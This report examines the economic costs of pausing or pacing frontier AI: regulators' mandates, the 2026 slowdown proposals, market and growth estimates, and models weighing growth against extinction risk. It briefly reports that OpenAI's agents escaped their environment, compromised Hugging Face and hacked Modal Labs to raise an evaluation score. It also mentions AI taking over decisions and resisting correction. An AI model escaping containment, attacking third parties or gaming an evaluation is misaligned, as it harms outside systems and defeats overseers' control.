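# Economic side effects of pausing AI development and the regulator's responsibility for them

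## What a pause restricts, and what a regulator's mandate covers

A pause on AI development is a binding or agreed halt to some AI activity, such as training or releasing models above a set capability or size. Pacing slows development without stopping it, for example by limiting how fast capability or computing power may grow. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that staff of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Either measure is meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and its economic side effects are the changes it would also cause in jobs, output, investment, innovation and a country's competitiveness. The size of these effects depends heavily on which activity the measure restricts. Whether the regulator must answer for them depends on its mandate, which is the set of purposes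 and powers the law gives it and the factors the law allows or requires it to consider.

### What stops and what continues

Developers train a large AI model by running a very large number of calculations, counted in operations (FLOP), over data on specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, and the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. After the main training run, developers refine the model with further training, called post-training or fine-tuning, usually on a smaller scale. They then run the model to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the power to restrict training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities, and a government could use one without the others.

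| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training | New models above a set size | Existing models, narrow systems such as self-driving cars, small-scale fine-tuning |
| Pause on release | Public access to a new model | Training, the developer's own use of the model, products already on sale |
| Limit on computing power | Training runs or chip clusters above a set size | Work below the limit |
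| Suspension of one product | One model or service | Rival products, the company's other products, research |

Actual proposals are less tidy than the table. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using today's models, and the treaty explicitly allows safe, specialised applications. But it would also restrict research towards more capable general models and require any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. A training pause on these terms would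 affect universities and small companies as well as the frontier developers.

The cost also depends on how much governments trust one another's monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar ban on large training runs that lets inference on existing models continue. If states could not verify what the chips were doing, they might switch them off as a last resort and also lose the economic benefits of inference.

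The effects of a pause also depend on how companies use the computing power it frees. Under the simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they must use all of it to serve outside customers, so they keep earning revenue while frontier training stops. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also considers a version in which the computing power previously used to build stronger models goes to safety research.

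A pause on release takes effect after the developer has paid for training, and it can be short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, a US government body, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluation misses its deadline, the developer may release the model.

Limits on computing power can set a threshold for total operations or for processing speed (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A threshold on total operations stops a large training run however slowly a company carries it out, while a threshold on speed restricts how much hardware the company can use at once. Two of the eight proposals the paper compares would also cap chip production, which would affect every chip buyer, including those that don't train AI models.

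Suspending one product is the narrowest measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses imminent catastrophic risk. Companies can also pause voluntarily. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

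### How a restriction reaches the economy

A training pause affects the developer first. It can still sell its current models, but it loses the revenue it expected from the next one. Investors who paid for data centres because they expected that revenue then have reason to cut their spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion. It also finds that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that restricts only their training leaves most of that power in use.

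A fall in orders next affects suppliers, of which there are few at the top of the chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Further down the chain are the builders and electricians who put up data centres. The economy loses little if they soon find other work, but if their skills or equipment have no other use nearby, the loss lasts as long as the halt and perhaps longer. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

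The slower effect is on users of AI. Businesses that would have adopted a better model keep the one they have, and productivity, the output they get from a given amount of labour and capital, grows more slowly than it would have. Laboratories also go without better models, so drugs and materials that those models would have helped to find arrive later. This loss is the hardest to measure because nobody knows what the discoveries would have been.

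Some of the restricted work may move to places or firms that the restriction does not reach. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists this movement, called leakage, among the risks of overregulation. Researchers can relocate as well as companies. With leakage, the home country bears the economic loss and the world gets less safety in return. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models and steal American methods.

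A pause also has economic benefits. Workers whose tasks a stronger model would have taken over keep their jobs for longer. Businesses avoid the cost of accidents the model would have caused. Schools, employers and governments get time to adapt, which has economic value if they use it. In the July 2026 statement, which Reece (2026) quotes, AI company staff ask for "the option to buy time to address emerging risks". *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that the balance of AI's gains and disruptions depends on whether institutions can help people adjust reasonably quickly.

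These benefits overlap with the losses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists slower social disruption as an advantage of a halt and slower AI benefits as a drawback, but these are often the same event. For example, a company that cannot replace its call-centre staff with software keeps paying their wages. An economist may record that as a job saved or as a productivity gain forgone, and an honest estimate has to include both.

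### Losses that end and losses that compound

An electrician who is out of work for three months and then returns loses three months' pay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release AI systems that anyone can download, and includes a similar cost, proportional to the length of the delay. Growth is different because each year's growth builds on the level the economy reached the year before.

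Suppose an economy produces 100 units in its starting year. It grows by 2 percent a year without a new technology and by 3 percent with it. If a pause delays the technology by one year, output after one year is 102 units instead of 103. The eventual loss depends on how the economy grows after that.

| Growth after the first year | Shortfall in year 10 | Total lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of about 4 percent in year 2, then 3 percent | None | 1 unit |
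| 3 percent, with no catch-up | 1.0 percent of output | 11.5 units |
| Still 2 percent, because the technology never arrives | 9.3 percent of output | 63.9 units |

The same one-year order can therefore cost 1 unit or more than 60. In the middle row, the economy stays about 1 percent below its original path for as long as the faster growth lasts. If the technology raises growth for only ten years, the delayed economy has its last year of fast growth in year 11, after growth on the original path has slowed, and so it catches up. In the bottom row, the delay causes a permanent loss, for instance because an industry moved abroad and did not return.

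A gain of one percentage point a year is large compared with some estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.55 percent over a decade, or about 0.055 percent a year, roughly a twentieth of the gain assumed here. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that their adoption in production remained slow.

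Whether AI would catch up after a pause depends partly on computing power. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever it is used for, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also has it growing during a pause. After a one-year pause, Gan's developer would have four times as much. It could then retrace its original path using an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half, but it would reach every milestone a year late. If it kept using half for research, and if four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, Gan's equations imply that development that would have taken 18 months would finish about five months late instead of twelve. Catching up this way requires investors to keep paying for new data centres during the pause, and a pause puts that spending at risk.

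### The range of mandates

A regulator with a narrow safety mandate must base its decisions on safety alone and may not consider costs. Some other laws do not mention costs, which leaves agencies and courts to work out whether they count, while others require the regulator to consider them. Many British regulators have a growth duty, which requires them to have regard to economic growth while they pursue their main purpose. A dual mandate makes one body responsible for both keeping an industry safe and promoting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also inspects to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

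A single statute can treat costs in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost and Benefit Considerations in Clean Air Act Regulations*, published in 2017, reviewed 67 provisions of the act under which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make rules. Thirty-four mention cost or economic considerations, eight imply them with words such as "practicable", and 25 do neither. Some of those 25 omit costs because Congress had set the standard itself, and others because it told the EPA to set standards on grounds of health.

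Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Mandate Clarity* mentions the delay and expense of obtaining authoritative interpretations of ambiguous terms in a mandate. A company waiting to learn whether it may resume training would bear both.

### Four duties

Saying that a regulator should "take account of the economy" can mean that it should estimate economic effects, weigh them in its decisions, choose the least costly way to reach a set level of safety, or compensate those who lose out.

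A regulator's mandate can include providing estimates of economic side effects. Section 812 of the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to evaluate the act's effects on economic growth, employment and productivity, among other things (EPA, 2015). The agency's first such study looked back over 1970 to 1990, long after the rules it covered had taken effect.

US consumer product law goes further. It requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to publish a description of potential benefits and costs with each proposed safety rule, according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The commission must also show that the benefits justify the costs and that the rule is the least burdensome way to reduce the risk, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §2058*. When the commission weighs costs, it might, for example, drop a rule for heaters because the expense outweighs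 the injuries prevented. When it has already decided how much risk to remove, it chooses the least costly means, which might be a cheap guard instead of a full redesign that would be no safer.

Compensation is a payment to those who bear the cost. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, generally pays farmers for flocks it orders them to destroy to contain avian influenza.

A regulator can have any of these duties without the others. The Congressional Research Service notes that executive orders require the EPA to estimate the costs of major rules even where the statute forbids it to consider those costs in setting the standard. Paying a farmer for culled animals does not require the department to weigh the farmer's loss before it orders the cull. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each AI company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. A regulator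 could help companies find the cheapest way to stay under such a cap without having the authority to consider whether the cap is worth its cost.

Sources disagree about who should weigh the benefits of regulation against its economic costs. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012), the OECD asks governments as a whole to ensure that the benefits of regulation justify its costs and to consider growth and competitiveness. It also wants regulators to be free of conflicts of interest. The Mercatus Center would give the task to the regulator, arguing that the EPA should consider costs when it sets air standards because the resources spent on compliance could do more good elsewhere. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which favours an independent regulator for frontier AI in Britain, concedes that the objection from economic growth has some weight. Opponents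 fear that a safety agency that considers the economy will lower its standards, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a legal scholar who makes this case about innovation and the US Food and Drug Administration. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock doubt that safer development must be slower, and look for policies that reduce risk without much effect on innovation. OpenAI, in its blueprint for a federal framework, wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI, which leaves open how much of that decision a legislature should delegate to an agency.

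## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI, and estimates of what a slowdown would cost

### Who has asked for what

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to try to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

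A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They explain in the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that they are concerned because the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter's only direct cost would be that of building the tools.

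On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek a global agreement. Companies would keep training models under this proposal. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

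Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but coordination lets companies keep their relative positions. This argument addresses developers' losses to one another, but users would still have to wait longer for better models. The Decoder describes Anthropic's proposals about who should pay for jobs lost to AI: broader unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches about 10 percent, and new taxes and redistribution if it passes historic highs. Those proposals are for workers displaced by AI, not for workers who would lose their jobs because of a slowdown.

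Altman replied in a post that OpenAI agreed and would also admit independent evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk's whole response was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

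The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants the halt that Amodei rejects. Its draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban large training runs and put most AI chips under monitoring, potentially for decades. It would also ban research into better training methods, because that research cuts the operations needed to reach a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit within the treaty's limit of 10^24 in a little over four years.

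Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, cede the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. They weigh these losses against the chance of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10 percent, but don't try to express the losses in dollars. To persuade governments to take part, they suggest that countries that join might receive access to AI infrastructure and holdouts might face sanctions. The plan leaves each government to decide whether to compensate its own companies and workers.

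### A model of a two-year pause

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (May 2026), a post by an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor, tries to estimate what a full pause would cost. In its scenario, an international agency imposes drastic limits at the start of 2028 and relaxes them in 2030. Data centres may not exceed a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because the rules also restrict some harmless work.

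In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8 percent immediately and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Frontier developers lose 69 percent of their market value, chip companies 56 percent, and the big cloud companies 34 percent. The author expects markets to overreact briefly as nervous investors sell and lenders demand repayment, so companies outside AI lose 12 percent at first but recover almost all of it within the year.

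The estimate assumes that spending on training falls by 90 percent, although cheaper computing power then leads to more inference. This assumption fits a ban like MIRI's far better than Amodei's pacing proposal, under which training would continue.

In the author's scenario without a pause, economic growth rises to 30 percent a year by 2040. The author presents this mainly as what investors will believe in 2028, which means that much of the estimated loss comes from investors giving up on a boom they had expected. If they never expect it, share prices will be lower before a pause and have less far to fall.

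Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without one. The lower rate softens the fall in share prices, because investors value future profits more highly when rates are low. At 11 percent, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $35 today, and at 7 percent it is worth about $51. People who borrow to buy a house would also benefit, though a share index does not measure that.

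The author varied six other assumptions one at a time. The table gives the immediate change in the S&P 500 at each end of each assumption's range.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training (25% or 80%) | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in available computing power (40% or 80%) | 24.1% | 30.8% |
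| Speed of AI progress after the pause (75% or 30% of the unregulated rate) | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (1 or 4 years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| How many easy tasks AI still has left to take on | 27.1% | 28.4% |

The first two matter most. The index falls by 18.9 percent when both are low and by 35.9 percent when both are high. The length of the pause hardly matters. If the regulator promised to lift the restrictions after one year instead of two, investors' losses would shrink by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about three for lighter rules after the pause.

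The model's revenue forecasts help explain this. AI revenue in 2040 is forecast to be $201 trillion without a pause, which is more than the world economy produces today, and $26 trillion with one. If the pause only delayed everything by two years, revenue in 2040 would be about $101 trillion, the forecast for 2038 without a pause. The other $75 trillion of the gap comes from the assumption that regulators will hold AI to half its unrestricted speed after the pause ends. By 2040, the economy with the pause is more than five years behind the economy without one.

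The sensitivity tests don't vary the 30 percent growth rate or the 90 percent cut, and some of the model's outputs are hard to reconcile. Its summary includes an implied loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, nearly twelve times the value it gives for the entire S&P 500. The author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary". The model is much more useful for showing which beliefs make a pause look expensive than as a forecast.

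### How much growth there is to lose

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think that annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at 4.5 percent a year takes nearly sixteen years to double, compared with under three years at 30 percent. They expect AI capabilities to keep exploding, but argue that these take a long and unpredictable time to show up in output.

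In September, the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper models how AI takes over cognitive work between 2026 and 2030 and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. It doesn't model a pause, but its scenarios indicate the gains a pause might forgo and the harms it might prevent.

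| Scenario | Output | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030 | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial, as implied by the median answers in a survey of US adults | GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030 | Employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent |
| Extreme | Growth reaches 15 percent a year | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

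In this model, output and disruption increase together, so anyone who expects a pause to forgo enormous growth should also expect it to spare a great many workers from disruption. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so output would have to rise by a third for workers as a group to earn as much as they did before.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula to estimate AI's effect on productivity, but their results are very different because their assumptions about the inputs differ. An agency that had to estimate the cost of a pause would face the same problem. Even with correct arithmetic, it could get a high or a low figure depending on the inputs it assumed.

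### What existing models would still deliver

Businesses could keep using today's AI models during a pause on training, and most have barely begun to use them. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption was growing quickly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. It found only small effects on national productivity so far, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

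Most of the gains from today's models are therefore still to come. During a pause, companies could keep connecting these models to their own data and redesigning jobs around them. Bayesian Investor's second assumption estimates how much that would be worth, and the median case attributes half of AI's near-term value to models that already exist. In that case, AI revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause and grows by 33 percent in the second.

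Nobody has measured the true share. If the lags that Moll and Imas describe are long, businesses would spend a one- or two-year pause mostly catching up with technology they already have, and would notice the lack of a better model only later. The loss would come sooner in fields that already use models at their limit, such as software and mathematics. It would also depend on the terms of the pause. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Part of that gain would continue under a limit on training size alone, making AI cheaper to use, whereas MIRI's proposed ban on research would stop much of it.

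### A fall in investment

A pause would affect construction and equipment first. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, has estimated the effect of something similar, a pullback from AI by investors of their own accord. Its group chief economist, Neil Shearing, puts the loss at about 0.3 percentage points of US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The United States imports much of the hardware, so part of the loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea. Data centres also take a long time to build, and developers have reason to finish those they have started.

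That last point depends on demand for AI services staying strong. Demand might hold up under a training pause, since people would keep using existing models, but a company that had planned a data centre for training would have to find another use for it. A legal pause is also more sudden than a change of mood among investors. The figure of 0.3 points probably understates the effect of a strict pause and overstates the effect of pacing.

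A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction. Stephen Brown, the firm's chief North America economist, warns that households may spend less if AI shares fall. In Bayesian Investor's median case, shareholders have lost $12.7 trillion after a year. If they cut their yearly spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $250 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of US output. Some of those shareholders live abroad, so US spending would fall by less, but the drop could still exceed Shearing's figure.

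Asian governments would have a stake in an American regulator's decision. In October, economists at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors economies in East and Southeast Asia, said an AI slowdown could weigh heavily on the region (Morningstar, *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says*, 2026). If Congress asked a US agency to estimate only the effects on the US economy, the estimate would leave out much of the harm.

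Some of the decline may happen even without a pause. Goldman Sachs thinks AI's boost to the US economy is nearing its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026). Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to shrink in 2028, the year Bayesian Investor's hypothetical pause begins. If a real pause began that year, its opponents could blame it for job losses that would have happened anyway, and economists would struggle to tell which losses the pause had caused.

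### Jobs lost and jobs kept

A pause could eliminate some jobs and save others. Builders and electricians would lose work as companies cancelled or postponed new data centres, but the losses would be gradual because existing projects would continue. Capital Economics sees fewer jobs at risk in technology, where hiring has been limited during the build-out.

The jobs a pause would save are harder to count, and announced layoffs are a poor guide to them. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make for other reasons, and layoff counts leave out people companies would have hired if not for AI.

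That omission matters most for young people looking for a first job. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They describe the effects on the labour market as a whole as small and mixed, with most of the transition still to come.

The gains and losses from a pause would mostly fall on different people, so a small net change could still leave many people much worse off. For example, an electrician who lost work would not benefit from a graduate's office job.

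A pause would save more office jobs if the threat comes from future models than if it comes from those already on sale. If companies are hiring less because of today's tools, a ban on training better ones won't bring the vacancies back. The ban might even speed up job losses for a while, because developers who stop training would have spare computing power. In Bayesian Investor's model, the price of computing power then falls and people use existing AI more. Cheaper AI would lead more companies to automate the work it can already do.

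Consumers might gain a little from a slowdown. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised memory chip prices and that AI had pushed up software prices, which together lifted headline inflation. Building data centres more slowly would ease part of that pressure.

### Whether development would move elsewhere

Trump's objection that a slowdown would favour China also applies, in a more general form, to any country acting alone. If American developers stop and others continue, the restricted work may move abroad. This can happen only if a foreign developer has enough chips and skilled researchers, and a model close enough to the frontier, to take over.

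If the nearest Chinese company needs around six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, American models would still be ahead after a three-month pause, but probably not after a two-year one. Catching up is easier than overtaking. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, as the AI Futures Project argues, they would slow down as they approached the level at which the Americans had stopped.

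Customers would have less reason to leave than this suggests, at least for a time. American models would stay on sale, so a business would get a better model by switching only once a foreign one surpassed them. The likeliest alternatives are open models, which anyone can download and run, and many of these come from China. Carollo and colleagues cite data from early 2026 showing that fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI, and a similar share of businesses, used open models. But open models' share of use has recently grown a lot on the low-cost platforms that heavy users favour, so customers may be readier to switch than the national averages imply.

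If the frontier does move, safety suffers along with the economy. An American regulator cannot inspect a laboratory in China, recall a model that people have already downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Even a regulator whose narrow safety mandate let it ignore lost sales would therefore need to estimate leakage, because its order might put the most dangerous work out of its reach.

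Supporters of a slowdown have three replies, the first of which is to coordinate so that rivals slow down too. MIRI's treaty depends on this, and Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else. Amodei also wants an agreement with China, and notes that the White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

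The second reply is to limit China's access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills that would do this. Such controls would slow China without its consent, but they may also make its consent harder to get, since the United States would be asking China to slow down while denying it the hardware to compete. One could answer that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, since it would want them lifted. MIRI's treaty would instead make China a joint leader of the agreement and aim export controls mainly at countries that stay outside it.

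The third is that the United States has room to slow down because it is ahead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says America and its allies start from great strength and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. But a six-month lead would last only a year if American developers worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept to their usual pace. Anthropic's own delay of six weeks would use up about a quarter of it. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the whole lead, so the plan works only if an agreement or chip controls also slow China down.

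Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that anyone has shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A lead could be in one capability or many, and could last for weeks or years. National power also depends on factors such as manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a small lead in models matters less than Amodei believes, a country risks less by pausing alone. This argument does not address the safety problem, because a careless developer abroad can cause a catastrophe without giving its country any lasting advantage.

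### Whether the leading companies would gain

A slowdown might suit the companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition is pushing AI companies towards bad outcomes and that regulation can change their incentives, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei's first essay appeared, Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve the existing order, because the leader keeps its customers for longer while its challengers wait to release something better.

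Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh, even though the company had just announced a delay to its next model. This is weak evidence because the shares had dipped the week before, the delay was short, and investors may have been responding to the prospect of legislation that would bind Anthropic's rivals, or to something unrelated.

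The charge of self-interest fits pacing better than it fits a full pause. In Bayesian Investor's model, a pause makes frontier developers lose a larger share of their value than any other group, because investors had valued them for products they could no longer build. Amodei rejects a pause and favours a speed limit, which is also what one would expect a self-interested leading company to prefer. The proposal may still be right, since a company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, but a regulator has reason to check who gains from the details. A 60-day waiting period after each new model would delay the leader as well as its challengers. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best model would let challengers catch up with the leader but never pass it, and a ban on all large training runs would stop them from catching up.

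## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Several economists have built models that weigh faster growth against a chance of human extinction. These models address how much economic loss people should accept to avoid a catastrophe, a question that estimates of a slowdown's cost don't settle. They usually include a social planner, a decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone and can choose how far AI development goes.

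### How much risk growth can justify

In the simplest model, from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a planner chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount every year from then on.

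The planner also needs a utility function, u(c), which measures how well off people are at each level of consumption. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The higher γ is, the less a person will risk for the chance of becoming richer.

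One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) in expected utility, because everyone may die. It also adds g × c to consumption, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. The planner should continue while the gain is at least as large as the loss, which is the case when

v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

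Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10. This is more than the initial value of a year of life, v, which is 6, so the planner starts using AI. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops using AI when v reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v(c) equals ū + log c. If today's consumption is 1, ū must be 6, and v reaches 10 when log c is 4. Consumption is then e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Reaching that level takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

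With γ = 2, v(c) equals ūc − 1, so ū must be 7. v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57 percent. The planner stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having taken a 2 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ falls to 5 and the planner never starts in any of the three cases.

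The answer changes so sharply because a γ above 1 limits how high utility can rise. With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all 6. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds 0.7.

This model assumes no growth without AI, which makes stopping look worse than it is. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, this cut the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

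Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth of 30 percent a year. The pause helped only when γ was low, and then only if the planner gave the future a lot of weight or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. A planner with a low γ tolerates more risk but gains more from the pause, because they intend to run AI for decades and a small cut in the annual risk protects more years.

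### When AI also lengthens life

In a second model, Jones's planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and faces the extinction risk once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives of 200 years |
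|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. On this model, the main loss from a long pause would be the delay in new medicine, which a regulator that counted only output and jobs would miss.

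Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the added weight lowers it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also doubles lifespans, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think risking extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows. The model also leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk has fallen.

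### A much stricter threshold

In the baseline of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. The planner accepts a one-off, immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, a far lower figure. Even the most optimistic forecasters often put the risk near that level. The paper lists an estimate of 0.38 percent from a group of "superforecasters".

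Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption is barely enough to survive on. Their equations give a threshold of 0.28 percent if today's consumption is roughly 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption. With Jones's value of 6 and everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 16 percent. A regulator who adopted either threshold would also adopt its value of life, which is much harder to notice than the choice of γ or the discount rate.

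The paper also breaks the chance of doom into parts. Transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, must arrive and then take over the main decisions. It must also have harmful goals from the start, or develop them later and resist correction. If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance when it is reached, the total risk is 19 percent. An agency could gather evidence on each part more easily than on the total.

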